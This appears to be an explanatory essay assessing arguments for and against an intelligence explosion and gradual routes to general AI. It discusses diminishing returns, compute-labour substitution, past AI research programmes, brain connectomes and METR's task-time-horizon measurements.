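Suppose instead that six months of the original two years go into manufacturing, which faster thinking can't shorten. The first four doublings then take 24, 15, 10.5 and 8.25 months, and later ones approach six months. Ten doublings take eight years instead of just under four, and computers never become infinitely fast. In the long run growth is exponential, as Kurzweil predicted when he rejected a sudden takeoff.

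### When each improvement is smaller than the last

The speed argument assumes that the same amount of research always produces another doubling. Walsh thinks diminishing returns are more typical of AI, with easy gains at the start and great difficulty afterwards. If each improvement is half the size of the one before, a system can improve itself forever and never become more than twice as intelligent as it was:

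1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2.

The limit of two depends on the size of the first improvement. If the first redesign adds g to a starting level of 1, the limit is 1 + 2g, so a first redesign that tripled the system's intelligence would give a limit of five times its starting level. Working faster doesn't raise the limit, even if infinitely many redesigns fit into four years.

Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that improvements can keep getting smaller and still add up to an infinite total. His example is the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which has no upper limit. This is correct, but unlimited improvement is not enough for an intelligence explosion, because it can be extremely slow. A system that improved in line with this series would need more than 12,000 generations to reach ten times its starting level, and about 270 million to reach twenty times.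 At one generation a day, reaching ten times would take 34 years.

Yampolskiy adds that a more intelligent system might discover bigger improvements than its predecessor, in which case returns might not diminish at all. The two series show that both outcomes are possible, but neither he nor Walsh measured how the gains of real AI systems change from one generation to the next.

### Would a faster mind be a more intelligent one?

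Hutter asks what would happen to people in a simulated world if the computer running it became faster. If everything in the simulation sped up equally, they would notice only that the world outside seemed to slow down. If only the people sped up, they would have longer to think about each observation and should make better decisions. But there may be a limit to how much anyone can work out from a given amount of information.

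Hutter also considers whether intelligence has a maximum. In noughts and crosses, players can easily learn a perfect strategy, and nobody can do better than that. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but no computer could find it by searching to the end of the game, so players can keep getting closer to it without reaching it. For the real world, Hutter uses a formal measure that averages an agent's performance over all the environments it might face, with more weight on simple ones. Scores lie between 0 and 1, and the highest belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run.

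If intelligence is measured by a score that can't exceed 1, it can't increase without limit. However, Hutter points out that a tiny difference between scores near the maximum might decide which of two competing agents wins. He also doubts that people are close to the maximum, though he can't rule it out. His argument counts against infinite intelligence, but machines could still become superintelligent, as Kurzweil predicts, if the maximum is far above human level.

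### Would a smarter machine design a smarter successor?

Good's argument works only if more intelligent machines are also sufficiently better at designing AI. Chalmers states this assumption as the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine could design a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, the 73rd successor would be about a thousand times as intelligent as the first machine. Chalmers acknowledges that denying this thesis might be the most promising way to resist his argument.

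Chalmers supports the thesis with the example of Alan Turing, arguing that a relatively small difference in ability between Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) replies that this is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design computers. If so, intelligence is distinct from the ability to design AI, and either could grow without the other.

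Walsh also distinguishes between doing a task well and improving the ability to do it. By 2016 deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but recognising speech better did not help the networks improve deep learning, which researchers still had to do. Yampolskiy calls this probably the strongest objection to an intelligence explosion. He replies that a superintelligent machine would, by definition, also be better than people at AI research. But that reply assumes a machine that is already superintelligent, and Kurzweil has to explain how a human-level machine would become superintelligent.

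A better reply is that AI research is ordinary intellectual work, so a machine with general intelligence should be able to do much of it. Walsh's example is also out of date. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) cites AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to invent algorithms. The company reports that AlphaEvolve found improvements that cut the time needed to train language models by 1 per cent. AI can therefore help to improve AI, although a 1 per cent saving is far smaller than an intelligence explosion would require.

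AI companies already employ thousands of researchers with human-level intelligence, and this hasn't caused an intelligence explosion, but automation could greatly increase their number. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after AI can do AI research, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. The automated researchers could concentrate on software, so they wouldn't have to wait for new chip factories.

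An intelligence explosion driven by better algorithms on fixed hardware is the most plausible version because it avoids the manufacturing delay. Even so, Hutter thought it implausible. Forethought also takes seriously the possibility that the gains would quickly fizzle out, and its paper *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* counts such cases as "recursive self-improvement".

### Experiments that thinking cannot replace

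In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that nobody could work out how cells age by reading every existing paper, because the necessary data don't exist. Researchers would have to run experiments, which can't go faster than a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider to learn anything new about particles. Simulations help, but they run faster than reality only because they leave something out, and someone has to check them against real observations.

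Kelly thinks that inventing new kinds of minds also takes experiments and trial and error. He asked Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially. Kurzweil replied that intelligence rises through a hierarchy of levels, and that each new level requires an exponential improvement in computation and algorithms. Exponential progress in both therefore adds levels at a steady rate.

Kelly calls this almost the opposite of an explosion, and he has a point. If each level took ten times as much computation as the last, a millionfold increase would add only six levels. Six levels above human might still be an enormous difference. But Kurzweil gives no reason in his answer to expect machines to advance faster once they pass human level.

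François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, says in an interview clip, AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, that self-improvement happens but typically doesn't lead to an explosion, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. In a 2017 blog post discussing an earlier essay by Chollet, the computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed that intelligence alone seldom explains why some individuals change history. But he argued that science has been accelerating because it improves its own tools. For example, physicists use computer simulations, and quantum physics helps engineers build better computers.

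Barak and Chollet can both be right, since scientists often get past a bottleneck by inventing a new tool. But Barak's history is weaker evidence for an explosion than it looks. The number of researchers has also grown enormously, so the history doesn't show that better tools alone would have kept science accelerating.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, puts numbers on the problem of slow experiments. In his model, a fraction r of the available experiments would lead to progress. With probability β, a researcher identifies the best one, and otherwise picks at random. The chance of choosing a useful experiment is

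β + (1 − β)r.

If one experiment in ten is useful, a researcher with β = 0.9 succeeds 91 per cent of the time and one with β = 0.1 succeeds 19 per cent of the time, so the first makes progress 4.8 times as fast. Even if useful experiments are extremely rare, the first researcher is never more than nine times as fast (0.9/0.1). In Luuk's simulations, a researcher who chose experiments perfectly needed 902 units of time to finish when each experiment took 100 units, and 9.4 when each took one.

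Part of the model's conclusion follows from its assumption that an intelligent researcher can't design a quicker experiment. The model also suggests that experiments are less of a bottleneck for AI research than for medicine. Luuk acknowledges that trial and error can be much faster in purely digital work. AI researchers still have to wait for training runs, though not for cells to grow.

### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

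Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that the intelligence of machines will grow explosively:

- The claim is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.
- A single bottleneck can slow the whole process.
- Energy, money and the laws of physics limit growth.
- Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it.

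Thorstad gives an example of how misleading fast growth can be. In 1960 researchers fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population growth, which implied an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead. Thorstad raises the same kind of doubt about a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

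Thorstad argues that ideas get harder to find, noting that a billion dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Similarly, keeping up with Moore's law took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

The chip figure does less damage to the speed argument than Thorstad suggests. With a doubling every two years, there were about 21.5 doublings between 1971 and 2014, so each one took about 14.4 per cent more research than the last (1.144^21.5 ≈ 18). If AI researchers double in speed each time while the work grows by 14.4 per cent, each doubling takes 57.2 per cent as long as the one before:

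T = 2 + 1.14 + 0.65 + … = 2 / (1 − 0.572) ≈ 4.7 years.

The extra difficulty delays infinite speed by only eight months. To prevent the explosion, the work needed for each doubling of speed would have to be at least twice the work needed for the previous one. Thorstad says that even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large over many cycles, but in this example the researchers' speed compounds faster. His argument about bottlenecks is stronger, because the calculation assumes that research depends only on how fast the researchers think.

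Thorstad's evidence that intelligence lags behind computing power is mixed. He cites a survey in which exponential growth in computation brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather forecasting. The weather forecasts support him, but the chess ratings don't, because each 400-point gain on the Elo scale multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds. More generally, Walsh points out that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it.

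Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that intelligence will quickly grow by several orders of magnitude. He accepts that diminishing returns may not be a severe problem for research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". Machines might become better than the best people in nearly every field without the sustained explosion he argues against. His arguments make superintelligence within months of human-level AI look unlikely, but they apply less to superintelligence that arrives after a decade or two.

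### Can more researchers make up for too little compute?

A software explosion would increase the number of researchers much faster than the number of chips available for their experiments. Whether the extra researchers could sustain the explosion depends on how well their labour can replace compute. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 2, a 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of compute makes a company use 2 per cent more compute per employee.

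Whitfill and Wu combine compute K and labour L into a single quantity of research effort. If both have equal weight, the formula is

F = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

Suppose compute and labour start out equal, and automation then multiplies labour by 100 while compute stays the same. With σ = 2, research effort rises about thirtyfold. With σ = 0.5, it almost doubles, and no amount of extra labour could more than double it. When σ is below 1, an explosion is possible only if ideas become easier to find so quickly that a fixed number of human researchers could have caused one anyway. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

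They estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got two opposite results. In the first version, researchers need computation of any kind. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used so much more of it that wages fell as a share of spending. The resulting estimate of σ, 2.58, suggests that compute and labour can easily replace each other.

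In the second version, researchers need experiments nearly as large as the newest models. Those models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation got cheaper. The share of spending that went to wages still fell, which suggests that hiring more staff can't replace running experiments. The estimate of σ is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

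The disagreement therefore comes down to whether small experiments show what will work in large models. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is a reason to think they often don't. But researchers can use scaling laws to extrapolate from small runs to somewhat larger ones with some success.

The data can't settle the question. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of full-size experiments never changed, and they warn that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate also depends on how they calculated the price of compute. When they used a different method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below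 the dividing line.

People could be a bottleneck as well. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) considers what happens if AI can do only a share α of research tasks, and people have to do the rest. Even with unlimited compute, L human researchers can then achieve no more than

R = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)),

where σ now measures how well one research task can replace another and is below 1. If AI does 90 per cent of the tasks and σ is 0.5, research capacity can rise at most a hundredfold. If the tasks can't replace each other at all, the limit is tenfold. A hundredfold increase would transform AI research, but an unlimited explosion requires AI to do every essential task.

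### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and eight other economists and researchers tried to measure the feedback loop in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask whether progress in AI would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stayed fixed. The answer depends on three elasticities, each of which gives the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 per cent. Progress accelerates by itself if

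(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on AI capability) > 1.

If the product is below 1, AI still speeds up research, but each round of improvement contributes too little to the next to sustain the acceleration. Even fully automating research wouldn't guarantee an explosion, contrary to Good's claim that one would "unquestionably" follow.

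Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They calculate that each additional point would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. Since companies introduced coding agents, the gain has been about 9 per cent a point. Over ten points, research becomes 2.4 times as productive at that rate, short of the fourfold increase required.

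This is the best available evidence that an intelligence explosion had not begun by September 2026, but it isn't very precise. The 9 per cent comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, not from a direct measurement of research results. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a leading model, and there are no public data on how much computation companies use to run AI systems as researchers. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation rough. They find that the gain per point has been increasing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

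Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish a more direct measure, the share of technical advances that AI produces. But that share is not the same as the increase in research speed. Suppose that AI did a quarter of the research tasks unaided and contributed nothing to the others. With σ = 0.5, the formula for human bottlenecks gives a limit of 1 / 0.75², or about 1.8 times the original research capacity, even with unlimited compute. In practice, AI also helps with tasks that people lead, which could increase the gain, but it needs supervision, which reduces it.

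Any acceleration might also be temporary. If AI improves only the parts of training where it can easily check its results, the other parts will start to limit progress. If two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, making one of them free only halves the total cost. Similarly, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can't become more than twice as efficient.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI could also become extremely good at improving algorithms without improving much at other work. Computers can test a new algorithm quickly and cheaply, but finding out whether a drug is safe takes much longer. An explosion in AI research might therefore not produce superintelligence.

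## Whether a long-term research programme can reach general AI by degrees

Someone who rejects the strong claim can still expect general AI to come from long, deliberate research. Ben Goertzel, who has led several attempts to build it, has argued this since the 2000s. He shares much of Kurzweil's optimism, including about machines that improve themselves. But he thinks people have to design a general intelligence, with dedicated funding, and that faster hardware only makes their work easier.

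Goertzel's 2007 reply to Kurzweil and McDermott, *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity*, credits Kurzweil with an excellent account of one plausible route, in which the first human-level AI is a copy of the human brain. Goertzel preferred to build programs unlike the human mind and let them act in virtual worlds.

In *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?*, Goertzel (2007) doubted that Google would reach AGI with great programmers and enormous amounts of data. He called AGI "a deep conceptual problem" that had more to do with understanding cognition. His own company, Novamente, would also need good engineers and plenty of data, but it would start from a theory of how a mind works.

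This sounds close to Deutsch's view that AGI requires a philosophical idea nobody has had yet. Goertzel disagreed in a 2012 reply, giving three practical reasons why nobody had built AGI: computers were still too weak, almost all the money went to narrow applications, and engineers found it very hard to combine many components into a system whose behaviour depends sensitively on each of them. On this view, most of the ideas already exist, and the remaining work is to put them together.

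Later events count against Goertzel's judgement of Google. Researchers there developed the transformer in 2017, and today's most capable systems owe much to the great coding and large amounts of data that he thought would not be enough. He can answer that these systems are still not AGI, but if they are even part of the way there, a theory of cognition was less necessary than he believed.

### Would more money have helped?

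Goertzel gave a talk in 2006 called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". Reporting from a conference three years later, The New Atlantis (2009) wrote that he had seven years left and that his original forecast had been ten years "if we really tried". That condition makes the forecast almost impossible to refute, because when 2016 passed without a Singularity, he could say that nobody had really tried.

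Goertzel's own survey gives little support to his argument about funding. For *How long until human-level AI?*, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) asked researchers at a 2009 conference on AGI when they expected various milestones. Most expected human-level AI within decades, and most favoured combining several techniques, as Goertzel does. But they doubted that massive funding would make much difference, especially if it went to only a few approaches. Their doubts deserve some weight because they stood to receive the money.

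Funders would also need a way to tell whether a project was making progress. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), Goertzel and eleven others tried to map the route to a machine that could match people across the full breadth of intellectual abilities. They required that it take on new tasks without anyone reprogramming it. IBM's Watson, which had just beaten two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, fell far short of that requirement. The researchers compared adapting it to another field with performing brain surgery on a person before each new kind of task.

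The roadmap set out seven milestones ordered by stages of child development, from an infant's reaching and grasping to an adolescent's abstract reasoning. Language models have gone through these stages in a different order. They could pass university exams before any robot could reliably tidy an unfamiliar kitchen, and they need no reprogramming to switch from law to chemistry. The roadmap's test of generality was therefore sensible, but its milestones were in the wrong order.

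Adams and colleagues also repeat a warning from the AI researchers John Laird and Robert Wray that a system that meets some of the requirements for AGI may be impossible to extend to the rest. Goertzel's own theory of cognitive synergy makes this problem worse. He expects intelligence to appear when the right components work together, so a system with most of its parts might perform hardly better than one with very few, and a funder could not tell a nearly finished project from a hopeless one. Goertzel (2014) accepts that measures of partial progress are controversial, while a test for the finished system could be as simple as whether a robot can graduate from school.

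### Five research programmes

Several organisations have tried long, directed programmes of the kind Goertzel had in mind, though none of them followed his design.

| Programme | Aim | Dates | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | Computers that reason and converse, based on logic | 1982–1992 | About 54 billion yen | Fast logic machines with few users |
| Cyc (United States) | A computer with common sense, entered by hand | From 1984 | About $200 million | About 30 million statements and some specialised commercial uses |
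| Human Brain Project (European Union) | A simulation of the human brain | 2013–2023 | €607 million | Brain atlases and shared software, but no simulated human brain |
| DeepMind (Britain) | To "solve intelligence" | From 2010 | Billions of dollars | Game-playing programs, protein structures and, since 2023, Google's Gemini models |
| Alberta Plan (Canada) | An agent that keeps learning from its own experience | From 2022 | No published total | Results on some early steps |

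The Fifth Generation project is a fairly direct test of whether faster reasoning hardware brings intelligence. Its engineers measured speed in logical inferences, such as concluding from "all birds have wings" and "a robin is a bird" that a robin has wings. They aimed for at least 100 million inferences a second, thousands of times what existing machines could do, and their last prototypes roughly reached it. But the machines still needed people to write their rules. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) explains that experts who write such rules leave out the common sense they use unconsciously, so the programs fail in unfamiliar situations. The trend that Kurzweil charts also hurt the project, because by 1992 ordinary workstations had become so fast and cheap that few customers wanted a special machine for logic.

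Cyc was a direct attempt to supply the missing common sense. In the 1960s the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had estimated that great intelligence would take about a million facts. From 1984 Douglas Lenat employed people to write such facts in a logical language, for example that a person who has died stays dead. Yuxi Liu, in a 2025 history of the project, puts the total at about 30 million statements and 2,000 person-years of work. Cyc had thirty times as many statements as Minsky had estimated were needed, but it never learned to read and teach itself as Lenat had hoped. It gained statements every year for four decades, but their number was a poor measure of how close it was to general intelligence.

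Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who inspired the Human Brain Project, said in 2009 that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's narrow goals and management. The project's leaders then moved the money towards tools and data that many laboratories could use. This was sensible, but it amounted to giving up the original target, which nobody knew enough about the brain to reach.

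DeepMind is the strongest case for Goertzel's general position. Mitchell quotes a 2008 prediction by Shane Legg, one of its founders, that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s. The company advanced by reducing what people had to supply to its programs. AlphaGo began by studying human games, while AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules. AlphaZero then used one method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and in 2019 MuZero learned to play without being given the rules to plan with. Outsiders could check that each program was more general than the one before.

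None of those programs could hold a conversation. The design behind language models came from another group at Google, and DeepMind took over Google's main work on them when the two groups merged in 2023. Yet reinforcement learning, DeepMind's speciality, later became the method that turned language models into reasoning models. So the early work on games contributed to more general systems, although hardly anyone in 2016 would have guessed how.

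Sutton's Alberta Plan, which he wrote with Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski, has the clearest sequence of the five. It lists twelve steps for the next five to ten years, beginning with a program that keeps learning from a stream of data and ending with an agent that increases a person's abilities. The plan starts from a real weakness of current systems, which do nearly all their learning before release. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a standard network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to distinguish two kinds of image. Its accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th because it gradually lost its ability to learn. Occasionally resetting a few little-used units prevented the loss.

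This is useful progress on the early steps. In 2025 Sutton still described the eleventh step, an architecture called OaK in which an agent invents its own subproblems, as a design with unsolved parts. The plan's timetable ends between 2027 and 2032, so in 2026 it is too early to call the plan a failure, but Sutton and his colleagues have not shown that the later steps can work.

The programmes that fell furthest short of their aims had committed to one approach from the start, whether logic, handwritten knowledge or biological simulation. DeepMind kept its goal but changed its methods. Five cases can't establish a rule, and Google's money gave DeepMind more chances to change course than Lenat had. But the pattern is consistent with the survey by Baum and colleagues, in which researchers had doubts about putting massive funding into a few approaches.

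### What a wiring map of a brain provides

Kurzweil's preferred route, reverse-engineering the brain, has advanced since the Human Brain Project began, and scans of the connections between neurons have improved most. In his 2010 reply to Myers, excerpted in Slashdot's *Ray Kurzweil Responds To PZ Myers*, Kurzweil wrote that the work would draw on many kinds of research, including studies of the molecules in single neurons, scans of their connections, and studies of the functions of whole clusters.

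In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the first complete wiring map, or connectome, of an adult fruit fly's brain. Researchers had cut a brain into thousands of thin slices and photographed them with an electron microscope. Software traced each cell across the slices, and hundreds of people corrected its mistakes. The map contains 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. At Kurzweil's figure of 200 calculations a second for each synapse, simulating the brain would take 10^10 calculations a second, which an ordinary home computer can do.

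The reason this doesn't give anyone a working fly is easiest to see in a simple equation for one neuron:

τ × dV/dt = −V + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + …

Here V is the neuron's voltage above its resting level, and τ is the time over which the voltage leaks away. Each s is the signal arriving from another neuron, and each w is the strength of that connection. When V passes a threshold, the neuron fires. The connectome shows which neurons connect and by how many synapses, and software can often predict from the images whether a synapse excites or inhibits its target. But researchers can't get the exact strengths, leak times or thresholds from a dead brain. The map also omits how connections change as the fly learns, and how hormones and similar chemicals alter whole circuits.

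Researchers have filled these gaps in two ways. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) gave every neuron in the fly's brain the same simple properties and assumed that a connection's strength was proportional to its number of synapses. When they switched on the simulated sugar sensors, activity spread to the neurons that make a real fly extend its mouthparts to feed. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) used the wiring of the fly's motion-detecting circuits and set the unknown values by training the network to detect motion in videos. Many of the simulated cells then responded much as real ones do in experiments.

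Both results make connectomes look more useful than Allen and Greaves's complexity brake implies. A crude model got the feeding circuit largely right, and training recovered properties that nobody had measured. However, Lappalainen and colleagues already knew what their circuit was for. Researchers can't train a model of a brain region on its task when they don't know the task, and they don't know it for the human brain regions that matter most for general intelligence.

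The MICrONS project, which published its main results in April 2025, addresses part of this problem by recording function as well as structure. The team showed films to a mouse while recording about 75,000 neurons in its visual cortex, then mapped the same cubic millimetre of tissue, which contains roughly 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. For the first time at this scale, researchers can compare what a cell responds to with the cells it connects to. The project also trained an artificial network on the recordings until it could predict how the neurons would respond to new films. Because the network learned from activity rather than wiring, it reproduces the tissue's responses but not its structure.

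A cubic millimetre is about a five-hundredth of a mouse's brain and a millionth of a person's. The images filled 1.6 petabytes, so a human brain scanned in the same way would take about two billion terabytes. Falling storage prices will help with that, but not with recording the activity of neurons deep inside a living person's brain. An essay on whole-brain emulation in The New Atlantis complained that "journalistic sensationalism and scientific spin" were normal in the field. Headlines about uploaded animals are a good reason to ask what a simulation can do that its makers did not train or program into it.

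At the present rate, detailed models of the whole human brain will arrive too late to help meet Kurzweil's 2029 date, but brain research may still lead gradually to general AI.

### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

All these programmes assume that a partial success is a step towards the goal. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought this assumption was unjustified. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he quotes the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who observed that when AI researchers first get a computer to do something, they treat the remaining work as a mere technical exercise. Bar-Hillel thought the step from being unable to do a thing to doing it a little was much smaller than the step from there to doing it well.

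Self-driving cars illustrate his point. In 2005 a robot car finished a long desert race for the first time. Mitchell quotes two predictions for 2020, a 2015 headline that readers would be permanent back-seat drivers from then on and an estimate that 10 million self-driving cars would be on the road. Waymo did open a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020, in part of one American city. Getting from the race to that service took fifteen years instead of the few that people expected, but the race had been a step in the right direction.

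Dreyfus thought Bar-Hillel had been too generous, because an easy success is a first step only if more steps of the same kind could eventually reach the goal. Otherwise it might lead in the wrong direction. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared the claim of progress in AI to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

Dreyfus's best example is STUDENT, a program from the 1960s that solved algebra problems written in English. It split sentences at words such as "times" and "equals" and turned the pieces into equations. Minsky wrote that it "understands English", but it interpreted "the number of times I went to the movies" as "the number of" multiplied by "I went to the movies". Adding more rules of the same kind would have fixed that phrase but left countless others. Dreyfus was right that improving programs of this kind would not lead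 to general AI, and researchers eventually abandoned the approach.

Dreyfus was much worse at recognising the right path. In 1972 he left out Rosenblatt's line of research because, he wrote, its followers had "produced no interesting results". That research led to today's neural networks, which easily handle the phrase about the movies. However, he aimed his argument at programs that follow explicit rules, and he allowed that the brain might resemble a large network like Rosenblatt's. In 1970 STUDENT looked like progress and the Perceptron looked like a dead end, and both impressions were wrong. The first-step fallacy is a good reason not to infer success from an impressive demonstration but, as his mistake shows, it doesn't justify inferring failure.

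Mitchell applied the argument to deep learning in 2021, listing Deep Blue, Watson and GPT-3 among the systems that people had hailed as steps towards general AI. Deep Blue and Watson support the argument, since neither led to anything more general. GPT-3 looks different now, because its successors kept the basic design and can do far more kinds of work. There is now a series of measurements over several generations of these models, which is better evidence than any single success.

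### How long a task can AI complete?

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can finish, where length is the time a human expert needs. The tasks are mostly in software. A system's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon may finish a one-hour task in five minutes.

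To find the horizon, METR gives a model tasks of many different lengths and fits a curve to its successes and failures. One can write the curve as

odds of success = (h / t)^b,

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are even. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, METR found that the horizon for 80 per cent success was about a quarter as long as the one for 50 per cent. That corresponds to a b of about 1, so the odds are simply h divided by t.

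With b = 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete 80 per cent of four-hour tasks, 29 per cent of tasks that take a person a 40-hour week, and 9 per cent of those that take a month. It would reach 99 per cent only on tasks of about ten minutes or less. A model with a long horizon can therefore still fail often at work that has to be right.

The recent rise is steep. Most of the figures below come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The last comes from The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, and the more exact figure for GPT-4 comes from METR's tables.

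| Model | Date | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (range 5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (published in May) | At least 16 hours (range 8.5 to 55) |

The time horizon grew at least 274-fold in the three years from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview, doubling about every four and a half months. Over the same period, the computing power a dollar buys rose less than fivefold at Kurzweil's recent rate. *METR time horizons*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, puts the horizon's recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of developers' computing budgets and can no longer expand as quickly.

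The estimates at the top of the table are very uncertain. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take a person 16 hours or more, so a few lucky or unlucky results can change an estimate a lot. METR calls measurements in this range unstable and warns against extrapolating from them. David Rein of METR wrote of the Opus result, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The general rise does not depend on those estimates, though. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR recalculated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new values fell within the old margins of error.

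Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the measurements are almost no evidence of whether AI will replace human workers. He objects, among other things, that the human times come from a very small and biased sample. If those people were all too slow by the same factor, every horizon would shift by that factor and the doubling time would stay the same. The trend would be wrong only if the error grew with task length, which could happen because METR has the fewest measurements for the longest tasks.

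Lee's other complaint, that the tasks differ from real work, is harder to answer, and he draws on METR's own list of the differences. A computer can score every task, which rules out most work that calls for judgement. The tasks involve no cooperation or competition with others and seldom require careful use of a limited resource, and a single mistake seldom has serious consequences. Lee adds that people at work often have to find out what needs doing, and may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well.

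### Is the time horizon a path or a tree?

The steady rise of METR's curve can't show that it leads to general AI, because a graph of a monkey's height as it climbed a tree would also rise smoothly until the monkey reached the top. Eighty years of cheaper computing can't rule out a ceiling for the same reason.

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested a simple model of this improvement, in which an AI has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake for each minute that a task would take a human. GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes then implies a chance of about 20 per cent a minute, and a horizon of 16 hours implies less than a tenth of 1 per cent. On this account, AI models became able to do longer tasks by making fewer mistakes, or by noticing and correcting them, and needed no special ability for long tasks. Research can deliver this kind of improvement by degrees, and nothing about it suggests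 a barrier at a day or a month. But it also means that the horizon could keep growing without the models gaining the abilities that METR's tasks leave out.

The curve also doesn't show changes of method. Reasoning models such as o1 were one such change, and later models also spend hours using software tools and checking their results. The systems' abilities improved continuously while developers kept adding new techniques. This weakens Dreyfus's objection that more of the same would never be enough, but it makes further progress depend on finding more new techniques.

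The best test of whether the measured progress carries over to ordinary work is evidence from that work, and the first results are less impressive. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Naam compared METR's trend with new data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He found that real work is messier and that AI can complete only much shorter tasks there. The length of the tasks that AI could complete with 80 per cent success in OpenAI's own work grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

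A constant gap would only delay the forecast. If real tasks were 30 times harder than METR's, the horizon would need five more doublings, which would take less than two years at the recent pace. Naam's claim that the gap is widening is more serious, because slower growth would add to the delay with every doubling. But the evidence for this covers only four months at one company, which may have changed the tasks it gave its AI as the models improved.

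### Do today's laboratories count as such a programme?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have much of what Goertzel asked for. OpenAI and Google DeepMind say they want to build AGI, and all three have had years of growing budgets and computing power. Unlike any of the older programmes, they also earn money from their unfinished products, so they don't have to persuade a ministry to wait ten years for a result.

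The laboratories have a fixed goal but, unlike a planned programme, pursue it by whatever methods work at the time. This resembles DeepMind's history more than the Alberta Plan. OpenAI spent its early years on video games and a robot hand, and moved most of its effort to language models after an experiment in predicting text went better than expected. No roadmap from 2015 contained that step. Because several companies compete, the field also need not rely on a single design, though nearly all of them have settled on the transformer.

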